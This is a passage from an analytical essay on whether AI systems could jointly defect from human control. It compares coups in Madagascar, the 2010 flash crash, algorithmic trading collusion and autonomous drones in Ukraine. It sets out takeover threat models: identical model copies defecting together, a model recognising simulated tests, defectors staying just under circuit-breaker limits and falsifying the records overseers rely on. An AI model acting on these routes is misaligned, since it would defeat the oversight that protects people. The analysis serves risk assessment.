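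Defecting systems could also hide behind people. Karnofsky's scenario includes human allies who act on an AI's behalf, and a popular colonel who took advice from one would have the same support from crowds and courts as any other colonel. Such support may be conditional and short-lived. Afrobarometer (2025), a survey organisation, found a year before the takeover that people in Madagascar rejected military rule but were open to the army stepping in against leaders who abused their power. Two researchers quoted in ADF Magazine's *Madagascar Faces Uncertain Future Under Military Rule* (2026) warn that the legitimacy of such takeovers often fades quickly, but the new rulers usually control the army by then.

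Human plotters have to guess what hundreds of officers will do, whereas copies of one AI model may act together readily, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. In Granovetter's terms, copies might all have nearly the same threshold, meaning the number of others that must defect before they do. If each of 20 identical systems would defect only after seeing another do so, none would start, and their operators could record years of perfect behaviour. A single fault or malicious instruction that made one system defect would then make the other 19 defect too.

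Mixing models with different thresholds would not always be safer, as the first army in the example shows. The safest arrangement includes many systems that would not join a defection no matter how many others had. Human armies rarely have units like this, but developers might be able to train AI systems to behave this way.

Operators could also test their AI systems by putting copies of a model through a thousand simulated coups and counting how many join when they learn that 5%, 20% or 50% of the others have. Nobody can measure a colonel's threshold this way, because the same coup can't be staged a thousand times. The results would be of little use if the model recognised the simulation and behaved as its operators wished, but operators would still have more information about their models than governments have ever had about their soldiers.

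Madagascar's coups removed presidents but did not permanently settle who ruled the country. CAPSAT put Rajoelina in power in 2009, and 16 years later it helped to remove him. Randrianirina depends on the same soldiers, and the authorities have scheduled a presidential election for September 2027. Other military rulers have faced the same problem, because anyone who helps them keep power can later change sides, retire or die. Forethought argues that coup leaders with AI forces could stay in power indefinitely, because they could replace even their closest supporters with systems that kept pursuing their goals. AI systems that had taken power for themselves would be equally secure if all the copies kept pursuing the same goals. If later versions developed different goals, some might eventually mutiny, though that would not necessarily return control to people.

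## Stock markets run largely by algorithms

CAPSAT made up about a twentieth of Madagascar's army, and that was enough to bring down a president. In stock markets, by contrast, computer programs place most of the orders, usually without a person approving each one, yet people have stayed in charge even when the programs' combined behaviour went badly wrong. The best-documented example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

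### How much of the trading algorithms do

EU law counts trading as algorithmic when a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. This holds even if people intervene in the process, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. A program that only alerts a human trader to an opportunity does not count. High-frequency trading, the fastest kind, uses equipment built for speed and sends an exchange at least two messages a second about a single share, or four a second overall.

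The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2021), collected figures for 2018 and 2019 from 52 trading venues. High-frequency trading made up around 60% of share trading, and slower algorithms handled part of the rest. Bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until mid-2019, when the algorithms' share jumped to around 80% within months. A jump that steep may partly reflect how venues classified their trades. The 80% figure combines government and company bonds and leaves out the many bonds that dealers trade privately.

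The IMF reported in October 2024 that algorithms did about 70% of US share trading and more than half of US futures trading. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.) In India, algorithms did 57% of share trading in April 2025 and nearly 70% of futures and options trading in the preceding financial year, according to NiftyTrader's *Algos Take Over*, which cites the National Stock Exchange. Businessline's *Algorithmic trading market to reach $1.55 billion by 2033* (2026) puts the futures and options figure at nearly two-thirds.

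Currency statistics measure electronic trading, which includes trades a person makes by clicking on a dealer's quoted price. *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025), published by the BIS, a bank owned by central banks, found that 59% of currency trading was electronic in April 2025, almost the same as three years earlier. The share that algorithms decide could be much lower.

| Market | Share | Period | What the figure counts |
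|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | About 70% | Data to 2022 | Algorithmic trading |
| EU shares | About 60% | 2018–2019 | High-frequency trading only |
| EU bonds | About 80% | Peak, third quarter of 2019 | Slower algorithms, on trading venues |
| EU derivatives | About 30% | Fourth quarter of 2019 | All algorithmic trading |
| Indian shares | 57% | April 2025 | Algorithmic trading |
| Currencies worldwide | 59% | April 2025 | Electronic trading, with or without an algorithm |

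### Orders and ownership

Delegation looks far more complete if each order counts as one decision. Suppose a pension fund's managers decide to buy a million shares, and an algorithm splits the purchase into 5,000 orders of 200 shares each. The exchange's computer then matches each order with a seller. By this count, the fund's algorithm made 5,000 of the 5,001 decisions, or 99.98%, even though the managers decided what the fund would own.

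High-frequency traders own very little at any moment. During three minutes of the flash crash they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the most popular US share-index future, but their net position is typically no more than 3,000 to 4,000 contracts. Their share of trading is therefore a poor measure of how much of the country's wealth they control.

Most of these algorithms are also very different from the AI agents in Christiano's scenario. Some follow fixed rules, such as selling a set number of shares every minute. Others use machine learning, which financial firms have relied on for about 20 years. Trading firms on the Euronext exchange told the Dutch regulator that 80 to 100% of their trading algorithms used machine learning in some way. The IMF cautions, however, that many of these uses may only produce a signal for another program or a human trader. In 2024, the IMF found little sign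 of autonomous AI trading agents. Exchange-traded funds in which AI chose the investments together held less than $1 billion, and everyone the IMF consulted expected people to stay involved for another three to five years, especially in large investment decisions. These findings are two years old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the SEC for securities and the CFTC for futures, jointly investigated the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report.

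Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%. Offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that factored in price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

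Other algorithms exposed a flaw in the rule. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a seller following the rule sells about 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the seller speeds up to 4,500, even though no new buyers have appeared.

Something like this happened. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, then began selling them at 2:41 p.m., and the E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. The selling algorithm sold faster because volume had risen. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of all trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

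At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed none (IFM, 2011). Buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. The selling algorithm was still running, and it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts, more than half of its total, by about 2:51 p.m. while the market recovered.

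There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price moves. Some of these firms then left the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but their staff could follow only some shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With few real offers left, some shares traded at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, such as a penny or $100,000.

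The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices were back to reasonable levels by about 3 p.m., and the main indices closed around 3% down. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels. Trades with smaller price differences stood, so an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

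### What made the crash reversible

The five-second pause worked because someone had decided on it in advance. Nobody at the exchange could have understood the situation and halted trading within the 15 seconds of steepest decline. People kept their authority over the market through a simple program that the trading firms did not control.

Prices did not fall far enough to trigger the circuit breakers that halt the whole US stock market. Regulators therefore added a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this pause with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent average price. They also lowered the first market-wide trigger to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020.

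A kill switch cancels a single firm's or algorithm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders over 45 minutes, and staff could not find the cause quickly. The firm lost more than $460 million. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks affected, because the rules adopted after the flash crash required a price move of at least 30%. A kill switch would have limited the damage but could not have reversed the completed trades.

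A trade can be cancelled partly because the buyer and seller do not exchange shares and money immediately. A clearing house between them guarantees that both sides will deliver. In 2010 traders had three business days to complete a share trade, so on the evening of the crash the shares and money in the worst trades had not yet changed hands. Since May 2024 the United States has allowed only one business day. Faster settlement reduces the risk that one side will go bankrupt before it pays, but leaves less time to cancel.

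Courts can act much later. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Regulators believe his orders contributed to the crash, although economists disagree about how much. The deception was deliberate and the authorities took five years to identify him, but the market had recovered without their knowing about him.

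### Changes and tests in 2025 and 2026

Markets came under strain in April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs. The S&P 500 fell about 6% on 4 April, not quite enough to halt trading. On 7 April, circuit breakers in Japan briefly halted trading in share-index futures. Currency traders kept using every method they had, including the telephone, according to the BIS. Voice trading remained vital for large transactions, so currency markets still have staff who can trade without an algorithm.

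In February, ESMA (2026) published guidance for national regulators on supervising algorithmic trading. It covers checks on orders before they reach the market, the testing of algorithms, outside suppliers and the use of AI. The guidance is not binding and adds no new powers to halt trading. India has gone further for the algorithms that ordinary investors use. Businessline reports that these algorithms must be registered and that brokers are accountable for them. The rules, issued in 2025, also let exchanges block all orders from a particular algorithm.

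In 2024 the IMF recommended that authorities adjust their circuit breakers for fast price moves driven by AI. It worried that many AI models might respond to a shock in the same way or shut down together. The study of AI agents in financial markets gives this concern some support, since it found capable models from rival companies to be highly correlated.

### Learning traders that collude

Algorithms can also learn to act together without any shock. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested this in a simulated market based on a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In that model, some traders have private information about an asset's value, while others trade for unrelated reasons. A large order from an informed trader moves the price and reveals some of that information, so informed traders do best by trading cautiously.

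When several traders are informed, each is tempted to trade less cautiously than would be best for the group. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they order.

| Orders | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both order 2,500 shares | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| First orders 3,750, second 2,500 | $14,100 | $9,400 |
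| Both order 3,333 shares | $11,100 | $11,100 |

The last row is the competitive result because neither trader could gain by changing only their own order. Both would earn more by limiting their orders to 2,500 shares each, but only if each could rely on the other to do the same.

Dou and colleagues first worked out when such restraint could last in theory, then replaced the informed traders with separate learning algorithms. These used Q-learning, as Yang (2025) noted in a workshop discussion of the paper. A Q-learning program records how well each action has worked in each situation, usually picks the best one so far, and sometimes tries another. The programs played the trading game repeatedly until their behaviour settled.

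The algorithms earned more than they would have under competition, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Prices also reflected less of the algorithms' information, which made the market less efficient for everyone else.

The algorithms arrived at this in two ways. The first occurred when there was little random trading and many investors ignored new information. An unusual price then signalled that someone had traded too aggressively, and the algorithms learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves. In the example above, a trader who trades too aggressively gains $1,600 once and then loses $1,400 in each round of competition that follows, so two such rounds make it unprofitable.

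The other mechanism is a shared learning error and involves no punishment. An algorithm might place a large order, lose money through bad luck and rarely place one again, so it never learns that large orders are profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. Algorithms that learn in the same way all come to trade too cautiously, and this keeps their profits high.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", which implies a secret agreement, because the Wharton paper itself denies any agreement or intent. He has a point, but other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. If the law requires proof of an agreement, the behaviour would also be harder to punish.

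The simulations suggest that isolation may not keep the correlated fraction low, because AI systems that cannot exchange messages may still coordinate if they can all observe the results of one another's actions. But the algorithms were doing what their operators intended, making money at other people's expense, rather than defecting. They also learned through many repetitions, losing little when an experiment failed. AI systems considering a takeover could not learn this way unless they could rehearse in simulations, and a failed attempt might be their last. Over-pruning is closer to the shared errors of language models than to a shared plan.

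### If the algorithms had resisted

By 2010, computers matched practically every trade on the main US markets, and hardly anyone approved individual orders. Delegating nearly all individual trades to computers did not make their results irreversible, because people could still stop the market and cancel trades. The exchanges, clearing houses and courts could do this without relying on the trading algorithms.

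Stopping trading also did less harm than stopping most other services would. The New York Stock Exchange closed for about four months in 1914 and for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Shutting down a country's electricity grid for four days would kill people, so grid operators who delegated the same share of their work to algorithms would be in a much weaker position to stop them.

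The crash is much weaker evidence about deliberate defection, because none of the algorithms was trying to prevent the pause, move its trades elsewhere or hide what it had done. An adversary could have stayed just inside the limits. Under the 2010 rule, a share that fell steadily by 9% every five minutes would never have triggered a pause, yet it would have lost 68% of its value in an hour. Officials would probably have intervened by then, but they would have had to recognise an attack designed to look like ordinary selling.

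Defectors could also corrupt the information people need to intervene. After the crash, exchanges could cancel the worst trades within hours because they trusted their own records of prices and times. The full investigation took almost five months, even though nobody had falsified the data. If AI systems also ran the exchanges' surveillance and the clearing houses' accounts, the staff deciding which trades to cancel might be working from records the defectors had written.

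## Autonomous weapons since the war in Ukraine

An army under attack can't stop fighting while staff check its software, whereas a stock exchange can close for days without much lasting harm. Jamming can also cut the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and a weapon that needs approval for every action is then useless. These pressures have been especially strong in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. By late 2026, drones carried out most of both sides' strikes, but people still chose nearly all the targets.

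Uncrewed weapons are not necessarily autonomous. In April 2026 Ukraine took a Russian position with drones and ground robots and no infantry (The Decoder, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, 2026). In a similar attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered the machines by remote control (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, March 2025).

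### The steps of an attack

The delegated share depends on which part of an attack counts. Armies had automated some steps years before others.

| Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navigating without a satellite or radio signal | Routine |
| Recognising a target | Routine |
| Final approach to a target that a person has picked | Routine |
| Choosing the target | Combat trials |
| Coordinating several drones | Small combat trials |
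| Deciding to launch | People decide; leaders have only talked of AI doing it |

"Routine" here means that ordinary units use the function, not that most drones have it.

**Navigation.** A drone that has lost its satellite signal can compare what its camera sees with stored images of the ground. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons, reports that the method has become cheap. The unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg, while a newer Russian module, Susanin, does the same job with a computer the size of a credit card. Russia fits Susanin to several kinds of drone.

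Recognition software on the drone picks out vehicles and other objects in the camera image. CSIS found that its range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in ideal conditions.

For the final approach, the operator marks a target and the software steers the drone into it, even if the target moves or jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade has described using the Bumblebee this way. The drone comes from Swift Beat, a company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), it can work with or without a pilot.

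Drones in a swarm have to exchange information and divide up targets and tasks, as well as recognise objects and avoid collisions, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group. In early 2025 swarming was still limited to small experiments. That September the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used swarm software from the company Swarmer in combat more than 100 times, usually with three drones.

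**Launch.** Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. In late 2026, commanders still decided when to attack.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best-documented case of a weapon choosing its own target is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the attack.

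An operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. As it approached, a small onboard Nvidia computer was supposed to find the final target, probably propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. But the drone failed to get round a nearby building and blew up there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

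The investigators found no antenna for communicating with an operator, and none of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting. A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator either, so this alone does not prove that the drone chose a target. The unencrypted code on the computer was stronger evidence, because it listed the kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. Ukrainian officials and experts supplied this evidence, and the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people did not appear in the newspaper's article.

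How autonomous the drone was depends on the definition. A person chose the petrol station, and the machine only had to choose an object there. That is enough to meet the American military's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is a system that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes a higher degree of autonomy, in which a person gives the drone a goal and it plans the route, finds the target and decides how to strike. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded such a drone, although Russia's V2U comes closest.

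The same analysis later refers to Russia's "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. According to The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, Bondar also concluded in a separate report that Russia had probably used such a system in combat. These statements are easier to reconcile if "fully autonomous" sometimes means only that no person picks the final target.

The scale of Russian use is also unclear. Ukraine said Russia had been testing the drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, but three days before the strike, a Ukrainian drone expert known as Flash said Russia was already using them on a mass scale (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*).

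Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. One Ukrainian unit had apparently tested such drones much earlier. Toggweiler's article *Ukraine*, for the Swiss news site watson, reports that autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck in a test that became public about two years later.

### Five years of figures

Ukraine relied mainly on imported drones in 2022, and artillery caused most of the casualties. Figures since then come from sources with different interests and measure different things.

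| Date | Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Ukrainian companies making ground robots | 0 | Government-run media |
| December 2023 | Ukraine's drone production target for 2024 | 1 million | Government |
| 2024 | Drones built in Ukraine | Nearly 2 million | Independent analysts |
| 2024 | AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying | 10,000 | Independent analysts |
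| March 2025 | Hit rate without autonomous navigation | 10 to 20% | Analysts, drawing on officers and makers |
| March 2025 | Hit rate with autonomous navigation | 70 to 80% | Analysts, drawing on officers and makers |
| March 2025 | Casualties on both sides caused by drones | About 70% | Ukrainian member of parliament |
| 2025 | Small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy | About 4.5 million | Government |
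| 2025 | AI guidance kits that Auterion promised Ukraine | 33,000 | Maker |
| Mid-2026 | Strike missions on both sides flown by drones | About 80% | Independent analysts |
| September 2026 | Battlefield strikes by drones | More than 95% | Former defence minister |
| January 2026 | Ukrainian ground-robot supply and evacuation missions | 7,511 | Government |
| October 2026 | Ukrainian ground-robot supply and evacuation missions | 31,398 | Government |

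The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones equalled 0.5% of the drones Ukraine made in 2024. Auterion's kits were enough to equip 0.7% of the attack drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025, but Auterion is one of many suppliers. No comparable total exists for 2026.

The two figures for strikes differ partly because of who gave them. CSIS estimated 80% for both armies. Mykhailo Fedorov, who built up Ukraine's drone programme in government, gave the figure above 95% while calling for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Neither figure measures drones' share of the damage. If most drones miss and most artillery shells are counted in barrages, counting missions makes drones look more important than counting casualties does.

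The hit rates warrant similar caution. CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who benefit if buyers believe that guidance software works. Drones also counted as accurate if they landed within a "reasonable radius". According to the study, strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed with autonomous navigation, but the midpoints of its hit-rate ranges imply a fivefold improvement.

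Ground-robot missions have the most consistent record, because Ukrainian units log each one in the same software. The number rose to 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), and to more than 30,000 in October, according to Укрінформ's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). It has grown by an average of 17% a month since January. These robots carry ammunition, food and wounded soldiers, usually under remote control, so the series measures how quickly machines replace people in dangerous places, not how many decisions the machines make.

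Armed ground robots are also becoming more common. Russian sources reported that Ukraine used 28 of them in one assault near Lyman, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Some armed robots have AI that helps the operator by detecting people and movement at long range, as Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* explains.

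### Software that proposes targets

AI has more influence over targets through command software than through the drones themselves. Ukraine's main system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines data from drones, satellites, microphones that listen for aircraft, and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. It also analyses video with AI, distinguishes friendly forces from enemy ones and keeps drones out of each other's way. By October 2026 its Mission Control module held records of more than 3 million strike missions, according to РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026).

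People approve the strikes, but software increasingly determines the information they see. CSIS reports that AI replaces 99% of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. An officer who approves a target may therefore be relying on a report that nobody has checked against the original recordings.

Operators tend to trust a machine's recommendation over their own judgement, and the risk of this grows when the software produces recommendations faster. This is how Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN summarise 2025 work by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's description of the system.

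Approving targets without examining them can greatly increase the defecting share. If software proposes 600 of an army's 1,000 targets and officers have time to examine only 400 of those, they approve the other 200, or 20% of all targets, without effective confirmation. CSIS argues that armies should treat such software as a weapon in its own right, since it can determine what they strike and when.

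### Russia, the United States and China

Much of what outsiders know about Russia's autonomous weapons comes from Ukrainian officials and from wreckage. Investigators have found the same type of Nvidia computer in Molniya drones and in a new cruise missile, the S-71M. Russia's long-range campaign uses far more drones than missiles. In October 2025 it launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities. Most Shahed-type drones have flown to coordinates that people set beforehand, so they add little to the share of targets that machines choose. Russia is also building Svod, a counterpart to Delta, and its drone units use another system, Glaz/Groza, that civilians developed.

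The United States has the largest published budget for autonomous weapons. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for the 2027 financial year, about 240 times as much. That request may not produce a fleet of the planned size. The group replaced a programme called Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of drones by August 2025 and reportedly delivered hundreds.

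In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps staff find targets, a permanent programme. The navy, the air force and the army are still building their own command systems.

China publishes no budget or fleet numbers for autonomous weapons. It displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but a parade does not show how much they can do without an operator. China's influence on the war is easier to see. It has restricted sales of important drone components to Ukraine, while Ukrainian authorities say about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

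### Two estimates of the delegated share

The delegated share depends heavily on whether we count drones with any AI function or weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding. Neither count exists for late 2026, so both estimates below rest on assumptions.

CSIS estimates that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. AI-enhanced drones were a tiny fraction of purchases in 2024, but recognition and navigation software has since become routine, so a tenth to a half of all drones might now have some AI function. If the two armies together use 500,000 drones a month, that would be 50,000 to 250,000. Far fewer drones choose their own targets. Those in the Zaporizhzhia attack flew in a group of about six, and one to ten such groups a day would be 180 to 1,800 drones a month.

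| What counts as delegated | Drones a month | Share of all drones |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI function | 50,000 to 250,000 | 10 to 50% |
| Selecting and attacking a target without a human choice | 180 to 1,800 | 0.04 to 0.4% |

The first estimate is between 28 and 1,400 times the second. Better data would narrow both ranges, but they would overlap only if the current estimates were badly wrong. Counting every uncrewed weapon as autonomous would give a still higher figure, close to Fedorov's 95% of strikes.

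The smaller estimate is more relevant to a joint defection, but even that is probably too high. The model on a Molniya recognises objects. It can attack the wrong one, but it has no plans that could turn it against the Russian army. A hacker or a faulty update could make many such drones fail together, but that would be sabotage or breakdown rather than defection. A deliberate defection would more plausibly start in the software that gives the drones their targets, especially if armies build it around general-purpose AI models.

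### The people a drone still needs

An FPV drone is a small aircraft that its pilot flies by watching live video. A typical strike with one drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS. They include the pilot, an operator who watches the sensors and any jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Guidance software can take over much of the pilot's work, but it does not attach the warhead or carry the drone to the launch site.

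People have to launch each drone, which sharply limits how many could turn on their owners at once. At 500,000 a month, the two armies launch about 700 an hour. If an average flight lasts half an hour, around 350 drones are in the air at once, along a front of more than 1,000 km. On the higher of the estimates above, about one of those would be choosing its own target. Attacks come in waves and long-range drones fly for hours, so the number is sometimes much higher. But an attack drone usually destroys itself on its first mission, and if the drones began attacking their own side, soldiers could stop launching them. They could also refuse an order to launch, as troops in several of the mutinies refused to fire.

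Ukraine's ground robots may eventually take over some of this work. The government aims to move all frontline logistics to robots, according to *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). By August 2026 it had contracted more than 22,000 of them, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025 (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions*, 2026). *Ukraine's Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (Khomenko, 2026) reports that the number of units operating them roughly doubled in the first months of 2026. As more units use robots, more people have to steer, load and repair them, so even a supply line of robots would depend on people until other machines could do those jobs.

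### Many drones, few command systems

Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and in the first half of 2026 its defence ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot. In the United States, each drone manufacturer supplies its own control software. A fault in one product would leave most of the others working, which keeps the share of systems that would fail together low.

The number of drone types overstates this diversity, because different types can use the same software. Ukrainian companies sell guidance as a separate module that fits many aircraft, and they often build it from the same open-source vision models. Russia's Susanin module is in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya, so a single bad update could affect all three.

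Command software is even more concentrated. Ukraine requires more and more of its drones and sensors to connect to Delta. American officials admire this integration. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that Delta joins every drone, sensor and weapon into a single network. CSIS recommends that the United States build a comparable system for all its armed services.

The military case for a shared system is strong, since separate systems can't easily share targets or keep friendly drones from colliding. But a shared system lowers the decisive threshold, while a variety of weapons raises it. If Delta began to label Ukrainian vehicles as Russian, crews using hundreds of different drones could receive the same false information and attack their own side. Final human approval would offer little protection, because the person giving it would be looking at the same map.

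Ukrainian units could disconnect Delta and return to radios, paper maps and drones that pilots fly by hand, but the enemy could attack during the confusion. An army could recover control of its software within a day and still lose territory permanently. A second system from another developer, with its own access to the raw data, would make the false labels easier to notice.

### Reasons for and against more autonomy

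Jamming gives armies the clearest reason to automate. CSIS notes that most drones become useless when they lose their link, but a drone that can finish the attack alone does not need one. A drone that searches for its own targets could also hunt moving vehicles far behind the front, where an army without a satellite network such as Starlink or a chain of relays can otherwise hit only fixed coordinates.

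Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another reason to use autonomous weapons. Russia has many more people than Ukraine, and CSIS describes removing soldiers from direct combat as Ukraine's central goal. Guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. A soldier can learn to use the autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day, so losing an experienced pilot does less harm to the army.

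Autonomy is also cheaper per hit, if the hit rates are roughly right. If a drone costs $500 and a guidance computer adds $300, the ordinary drone costs about $3,300 per hit with a 15% chance of success, while the guided one costs about $1,100 with a 75% chance. At those hit rates, guidance would save money even if it made the drone four times as expensive.

The case for letting drones choose the target is weaker than the case for letting them steer themselves to it. Most of the improvement from autonomy comes in navigation and the final approach, which work just as well when a person has chosen the target. Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which keeps the pilot in control but limits the drone's range.

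Poor reliability is another obstacle. CSIS lists sensor failures in bad weather and difficulty with fast or camouflaged targets. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reports that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue instead that existing hardware and software could already complete an attack without a person, and that even a 25% error rate would not matter because the weapons are so numerous.

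An army can make up for drones that miss by sending more of them, but this doesn't make up for drones that hit the wrong target. If an army sent out 1,800 such drones in a month and a quarter attacked the wrong thing, there would be 450 mistaken attacks. A commander with infantry nearby could not accept that, but one who was attacking a distant city and cared little about its civilians might. This may be why both countries have tested these weapons well behind enemy lines, in Zaporizhzhia and Crimea, where the drones were unlikely to hit their own side.

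Commanders also prefer to make the decision to attack themselves. Ukrainian forces told CSIS in 2025 that they wanted as much autonomy as possible in everything else. By 2026 Ukraine was testing drones that selected their own targets, so that preference had already weakened. Fedorov has since launched his Army of Robots, which is meant to put machines in the most dangerous battlefield roles (Mukhina, 2026, in *War's next tech leap*). The project could greatly increase the number of robots at the front while people still made every decision to fire. It would bring the armed forces closer to the decisive threshold if AI also took over from the people who steer, load and deploy the robots.

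## AI agents in infrastructure, companies and AI laboratories

Figures for civilian use of AI rarely distinguish software that gives advice from software that makes decisions. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. That figure counts a furniture maker that drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same way as a lender whose software refuses loans by itself.

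AI's work can be sorted into three grades. AI advises when a person reads its suggestion and then does the work. It acts after approval when it prepares an action and waits for someone to accept it. It acts alone when its actions take effect without anyone's approval, as when a driverless taxi changes lanes.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a finer scale of five levels based on the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches it. They argue that autonomy is a design decision and need not follow from a model's capability. A company can therefore switch a function from requiring human approval to full autonomy in an afternoon by changing a setting, without changing its answer to Eurostat's survey.

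### Electricity

Power grids were highly automated long before AI agents existed. When a tree falls on a line, a protective relay disconnects the line within a fraction of a second. Every few seconds, a control program adjusts the output of selected power stations to keep the grid's frequency steady. In most American wholesale markets, another program calculates every five minutes how much each station should produce. People could not approve each of these actions in time. Control-room staff watch the results, override the programs when necessary and handle less routine decisions, such as taking a line out of service for repairs.

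If every automatic adjustment counts as a decision, the share of decisions delegated to programs is close to 100%, as it is for stock market orders. But these programs follow fixed rules or solve a fixed mathematical problem, so they cannot defect, though they can break down.

Machine learning has a larger role in forecasting demand and the output of wind and solar farms. These forecasts are only advisory, but operators use them to schedule power stations. Suppose a corrupted forecast predicts peak demand of 36 gigawatts and the actual peak is 40. With a reserve of 3 gigawatts, the grid would be 1 gigawatt short, even though staff had approved every step of the schedule.

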